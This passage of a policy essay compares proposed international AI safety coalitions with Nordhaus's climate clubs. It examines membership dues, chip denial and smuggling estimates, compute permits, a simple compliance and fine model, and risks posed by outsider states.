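Members also need to be able to rely on the benefit. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The coalition's leading supplier would have to give up some of its freedom to make such decisions alone. To address this problem, O'Keefe suggested procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful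 members.

Ryan objects mainly that the dangers cross the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with the help of AI would threaten people everywhere, and a coalition would struggle to verify what happens in countries it excludes. Those countries would also have little reason to accept rules they had no part in writing, an objection that applies to climate clubs too. Ryan notes that the NPT and its inspection system were designed for rivals as well as friends. He would start a United Nations process on verification and give a body broader than any one coalition the authority to certify the most dangerous systems.

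This objection is strong against a closed coalition but weaker against a club that admits any country willing to accept inspections. Broad membership also does not solve the problem of holdouts. The NPT has 191 parties, yet Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea acquired them after being a party. Ryan's proposals would give more countries a say in the rules, but he does not explain what would make a reluctant country accept them.

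In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) focus more on where companies build data centres. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, but they argue that power shortages and local opposition will prevent companies from building all their data centres there. They want democracies to speed up one another's projects and invest together in weak parts of the supply chain. Members would gain investment and more influence over AI.

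Their coalition is a "loose network of partners" that need not agree on every aspect of AI policy. They recommend joint safety research and common standards for transparency and incident reporting, but do not make either a condition of membership. They expect safety to benefit indirectly, because a clear lead over authoritarian countries would put democracies under less pressure to cut corners. This may be right, but nothing in the design discourages a member from free-riding by benefiting from the investment and the lead while regulating its own companies lightly.

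They do see that a coalition hosting even a small share of the world's AI computing could impose real costs by threatening to take it offline, much as oil exporters can by cutting production. To become a club in Nordhaus's sense, the coalition would have to tie this threat to a safety rule.

The US government launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure key parts of the AI supply chain, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the government plans an investment consortium to support the effort. They think the initiative shares some of the reasoning behind their own proposal. As they describe it, Pax Silica deals with supply and investment and does not require members to follow any AI safety rule, so it is not a safety club. It could still give the United States and its partners control over goods that such a club might withhold.

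The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed in November 2026, calls for safety measures but has no deadlines, common limits on risk or known penalty for outsiders. It therefore gives reluctant countries little reason to join, much like the voluntary climate clubs governments have built so far.

### The link to Nordhaus

No AI proposal appears to apply Nordhaus's model explicitly, although the literature is too large to be sure. The papers by Trager and colleagues, Belfield, and Scher and colleagues do not cite his work, and O'Keefe's essay never mentions him. The proposals probably resemble climate clubs because they borrow from older agreements that also made access to trade or technology depend on following a rule.

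The four AI designs also lack an estimate like Nordhaus's of which countries would join on what terms, so they do not show how strict a safety rule could be before countries preferred to stay out.

| Proposal | Dues | Benefit to members | Penalty on outsiders | Can China join? | Cites Nordhaus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certified AI regulation, possibly with compulsory trade bans | Trade in AI goods | Import bans, optional chip denial | Yes, if certified | No |
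| O'Keefe | Safety regulation, benefit-sharing, export controls | Chips, models and aid | Loss of chips, cloud computing and models | Left open | No |
| Belfield | Safeguards checked by an agency | Advanced chips | Chip denial | Possibly later | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Halt to frontier training, limits on research | Supervised chips | Chip denial, sanctions, possible disruption | Yes, as a founder | No |
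| Amodei | Coordinated regulation; no clear entry rule | Chips and technology | Restricted access for adversaries | Not at first | No known link |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | No required safety rule | Investment and influence | None tied to safety | No, it is the main competitor | No known link |
| Pax Silica | No known safety rule | Secure supply and investment | None known that is tied to safety | Unclear | No known link |
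| Paris Call | Safety measures without deadlines or common limits | None known that is reserved for members | None known | Unclear | No known link |

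## Does the reasoning carry over from carbon to AI?

The AI proposals borrow the structure of a climate club, but that structure worked in Nordhaus's model partly because of facts about carbon, only some of which hold for AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, one country's cuts help every other country, and a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

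In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues set out the case for treating AI safety as a global public good. If safeguards prevent an AI catastrophe, every country benefits, including those that contributed nothing. A developer pays for its safety work but receives only part of the benefit, so it does too little. Governments have the same reason to leave the work to others.

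Some of what goes into AI safety is not a public good, because chips, money and skilled researchers are scarce, and a company can keep a safety technique secret for a while. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that public goods depend on their contributors in different ways. A stable climate depends on total emissions, so a ton cut in Brazil can replace a ton cut in Canada. A breakthrough in making AI systems reliable needs only one successful effort, which a single rich country might pay for. Preventing an accident may depend on the least careful country, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. A club seems most useful for preventing accidents, but it would also need nearly every country to join.

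The larger difference is rivalry. A state that cuts emissions gives up some output, while a state that slows AI development may also lose a lead to a rival. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which both states would be better off putting safety first, but each fears that the other will pursue weapons or economic advantage instead. In Nordhaus's model, a country's cost of cutting emissions does not depend on what other countries do. In an AI race, what a state loses by slowing down depends on whether its rival slows down too, because neither loses its lead if both slow down equally. Rivalry therefore makes a deal between the leaders more valuable but also makes cheating on it more tempting.

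The delay before benefits arrive may be a smaller obstacle for AI than for carbon. Nordhaus noted that the present generation pays for emission cuts while later generations get most of the benefit. Serious harm from AI could come soon enough to affect the governments that decide whether to prevent it.

### What states would do alone

Nordhaus's formula can be adapted to suggest how much precaution states would take without an agreement. The calculation is an illustration, not an estimate from the literature. In the climate version, a country's share of world output stands for both its emissions and the damage it suffers. For AI these two shares differ, so let *w* be a state's share of the world's AI compute and *h* its share of the harm. A state receives only the fraction *h* of the benefit from its own precaution, and it stops when the next step would cost more than that. The average, weighted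 by compute, is this fraction of the efficient level:

Σ wᵢ × hᵢ

| | Share of compute (*w*) | Share of harm (*h*) | *w* × *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 percent | 26 percent | 19 percent |
| China | 15 percent | 17 percent | 2.5 percent |
| European Union | 5 percent | about 18 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Total | 95 percent | | about 23 percent |

The compute shares are rounded from *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note (Haag 2025). Harm is assumed to scale with GDP, as in Nordhaus's model. The American and Chinese GDP figures come from IMF projections reported in *World's largest economies in 2026*, and the EU figure is approximate. The countries left out would add at most 0.2 points.

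Countries acting alone would take less than a quarter of the efficient precaution in AI. That is about twice the 12 percent that Nordhaus calculated for carbon, because most of the compute is in the United States, which has the largest economy. It therefore has enough at stake to take some precautions whatever others do.

The compute data are poor, but they don't affect the result much. Haag's figures cover only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and the Chinese ones are unreliable. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records to put the American share since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent. With those figures the total is about 21 percent. The result depends much more on the harm shares. In a pandemic that killed people everywhere, harm might follow population instead of GDP. The American share of the harm would then be about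 4 percent, and the total would fall to about 6 percent.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to count each other's harm as well as their own. Each would go to about 42 percent of the efficient level of precaution, and the world average would rise to 39 percent. But if costs rise with the square of precaution, as Nordhaus assumed for emission cuts, China would gain while the United States would only roughly break even, because it would do most of the slowing. The United States would therefore have little reason to sign unless it got something else in return.

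The analysis so far leaves out the AI race between states. Let *r* be the advantage a state loses to its rival for each unit of harm that its precaution prevents worldwide. The state then takes precautions only up to *h* − *r*. If *r* is 10 percent for both the United States and China, the total falls from 23 percent to about 14 percent. If *r* is 26 percent for the United States, it takes no precautions. As long as the rival gains what the state loses, the efficient level of precaution stays the same, so the race widens the gap that a club would have to close. Nobody has measured *r*, and the formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to compute and that care in one country can make up for carelessness in another.

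### What the dues would be

AI has no measure as easy to compare and bargain over as Nordhaus's minimum carbon price.

A compute threshold is the closest AI equivalent to a limit on carbon emissions. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph points out that cloud companies already meter compute by the hour for each chip, but concedes, "Compute is not harm". The same amount of compute could train a harmless weather model or a model that helps people make weapons. Developers can also split a large training run into pieces that each stay below the threshold. And as training methods improve, a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models.

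Licensing rules can follow the danger more closely, because regulators look at what a model can do and how well its developer protects it, but they are harder to compare between countries. A government could set up a licensing agency that approves everything, and other members would need inspectors to find out. This matters because Nordhaus's penalty depends only on whether a country is in the club. He considered this essential because it gives countries only two policies to choose between. A carbon price of $24 clearly falls short of a $25 minimum, but there is no such clear line between adequate and inadequate licensing systems.

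Christoph proposes tradable compute permits, modelled on carbon markets. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them. Developers would need permits for each such run and could trade them. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits. If a careful developer had a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one a multiplier of 2, the careless one would need four times as many permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

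Christoph takes encouragement from the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005 with too many permits and a price crash. Emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47 percent, though other policies and cheaper clean energy probably account for part of the decline.

If an international club used permits as its dues, members would have to bargain over national shares, which Nordhaus wanted to avoid. With a common charge on compute, they would again bargain over only one number, but a developer willing to pay could still go ahead with a dangerous run. The risk multiplier makes the dues depend on expert judgement, which governments may dispute.

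Without an agreed unit, a coalition also cannot tell whether its members are taking the cheapest precautions first, or at what point the dues of membership exceed the penalty for staying out. Nordhaus could measure dues and penalties in dollars, but it is not yet clear what unit would work for AI.

### Whether denying chips works as a penalty

Unlike Nordhaus's small tariff, a refusal to sell chips costs the seller money. China bought almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A coalition could tax chip exports to outsiders instead of banning them. That would bring in revenue, but the outsiders would get the chips.

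Smuggling weakens a ban further. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips. The estimate draws on indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, and on reports about the Chinese market where they are resold. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

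Smuggled chips can cost perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. For the buyer, the markup works like a steep tariff, but the smugglers collect it. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which American export controls generally allow, so a coalition would have to cover cloud services too.

A country can also find other suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that after official Nvidia exports to China paused, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of new AI computing power by April 2026. Withholding chips also puts little pressure on a government that would rather do without them. When the United States lifted its restrictions on exporting the H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it.

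China may also retaliate with its own export controls, a possibility Nordhaus's model leaves out. In 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of several rare earth metals, which manufacturers use in magnets and electronics.

There is also good evidence that chip controls hurt China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing rented abroad, and that this share had fallen. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. China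 is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, by Epoch AI's estimate, so it would probably suffer more if both sides restricted trade.

Chip denial can therefore greatly reduce an outsider's computing power without eliminating it. This does not show that denial would persuade a country to adopt safety rules, because the United States has not offered China chips in exchange for adopting them.

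### Whether members would comply

Nordhaus assumed in 2015 that countries carry out what they agree to. A simple model posted on an online forum in 2026 drops this assumption for AI developers. Its author reports no formal training in computer science or game theory, and the numbers are only illustrative, but the logic is useful.

In the author's example, membership is worth 0.48 units to a developer, and following the rules costs 0.20. A developer that joins but secretly cheats saves that 0.20 and gains another 0.35, but spends 0.10 on hiding the violation. Before any fine, cheating is therefore worth 0.45 more than compliance. A cheater has a 50 percent chance of a fine and an honest member a 6 percent chance of one by mistake. The fine has to meet two conditions:

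- To deter cheating, it must be more than 0.45 ÷ (0.50 − 0.06), or 1.02 units.
- To keep honest developers from staying out, it must be less than (0.48 − 0.20) ÷ 0.06, or 4.67 units.

A fine below this range leaves cheating profitable, and one above it makes membership too risky. The range depends heavily on the chance of catching a cheater. If that chance falls to 25 percent, the minimum fine rises to 2.37 units. Below about 16 percent, no fine can deter cheating without making membership too risky. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of chip diversion is detected, and considers rates as low as 10 percent plausible. Inspectors with access to data centres might detect more, but a government hiding a training project would have more resources than a smuggler.

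The value of membership also depends on how much frontier AI capacity the agreement covers. In the example, membership is worth 0.48 because the agreement covers 60 percent. If it covered only 30 percent, membership would be worth 0.24, and any fine large enough to deter cheating would leave honest developers no better off inside the agreement than outside it.

The model describes a single developer making one decision, and a state is harder to fine than a developer. A coalition could expel a government that cheated and stop selling it chips, but that government could keep using the chips it already had and any AI model it had trained in secret. A country that secretly exceeds its emissions limit for a year gains much less of lasting value.

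### Rewards that spread the danger

Tariff-free trade does not usually make climate change much worse, but chips and AI models can give a new member the means to cause the harm that the coalition wants to prevent. O'Keefe worries, for example, that a country might take them and leave. Sharing safety research can also add to the danger. Blomquist and colleagues note that better tools for understanding how a model works could improve oversight but also help developers build riskier systems. They think coalitions can more safely share testing procedures, incident reporting and monitoring tools.

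A coalition could share the benefits of AI without sharing control by paying members cash or letting them use models that run in the founders' data centres. Christoph would use revenue from permit auctions to pay for auditors and safety testing in countries that lack them. Such rewards spread little dangerous capability, but they leave the recipients dependent on the founders. Giving members chips on their own territory, copies of the models, or a vote on how the founders use their models would shift power as well as wealth.

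Other countries may doubt that the founders would keep sharing AI's benefits, since founders that gained a decisive lead might have little reason to. The American order in June 2026 to suspend foreign access to two Anthropic models showed how quickly a government can withdraw a service that runs in its own country. A member can rely more on chips it holds itself, but the coalition cannot easily take those back if the member leaves. Blomquist and colleagues add that developing countries are unlikely to accept promises of future abundance in place of a say in the rules now.

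### When one outsider is enough

Nordhaus's club can tolerate a few outsiders because climate damage in his model rises steadily with total emissions. If members produce 95 percent of emissions, the other 5 percent does limited harm, and the members can cut more to make up for it.

Nordhaus pointed out that a catastrophic threshold, a level of world emissions beyond which damage becomes unlimited, would raise a different set of design problems. Many combinations of national cuts would keep emissions below the threshold, so countries could argue endlessly about who should make them. An agreement might survive one country leaving but not several countries entering and leaving.

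AI could be harder still, because a single project might cause the catastrophe. Even a climate threshold depends on total emissions, so extra cuts by members can offset an outsider's emissions. But extra caution in one country does not make a dangerous AI system in another any safer.

A partial club could still be worth having. Suppose five states each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If four of them form a club that removes their own risk entirely, the chance falls to 10 percent. To reduce it further, the members have to change what the fifth state does, because being more careful themselves would no longer help.

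Supporters of a chip coalition can reply that it would do this even if the fifth state never joined. An outsider short of chips would develop dangerous systems later, and the members could use the delay to improve their safeguards and defences. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei support this argument for the very largest projects.

The case for restricting chips is weaker for smaller training runs. By Scher and colleagues' figures for the H100, China's estimated stock of smuggled chips could in principle reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit they propose in about half an hour. As Haag noted, the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched or nearly matched American models on several benchmarks by 2025, when China had about 14 percent of high-end AI computing. The time a coalition could gain therefore depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs, and better training methods keep lowering that amount.
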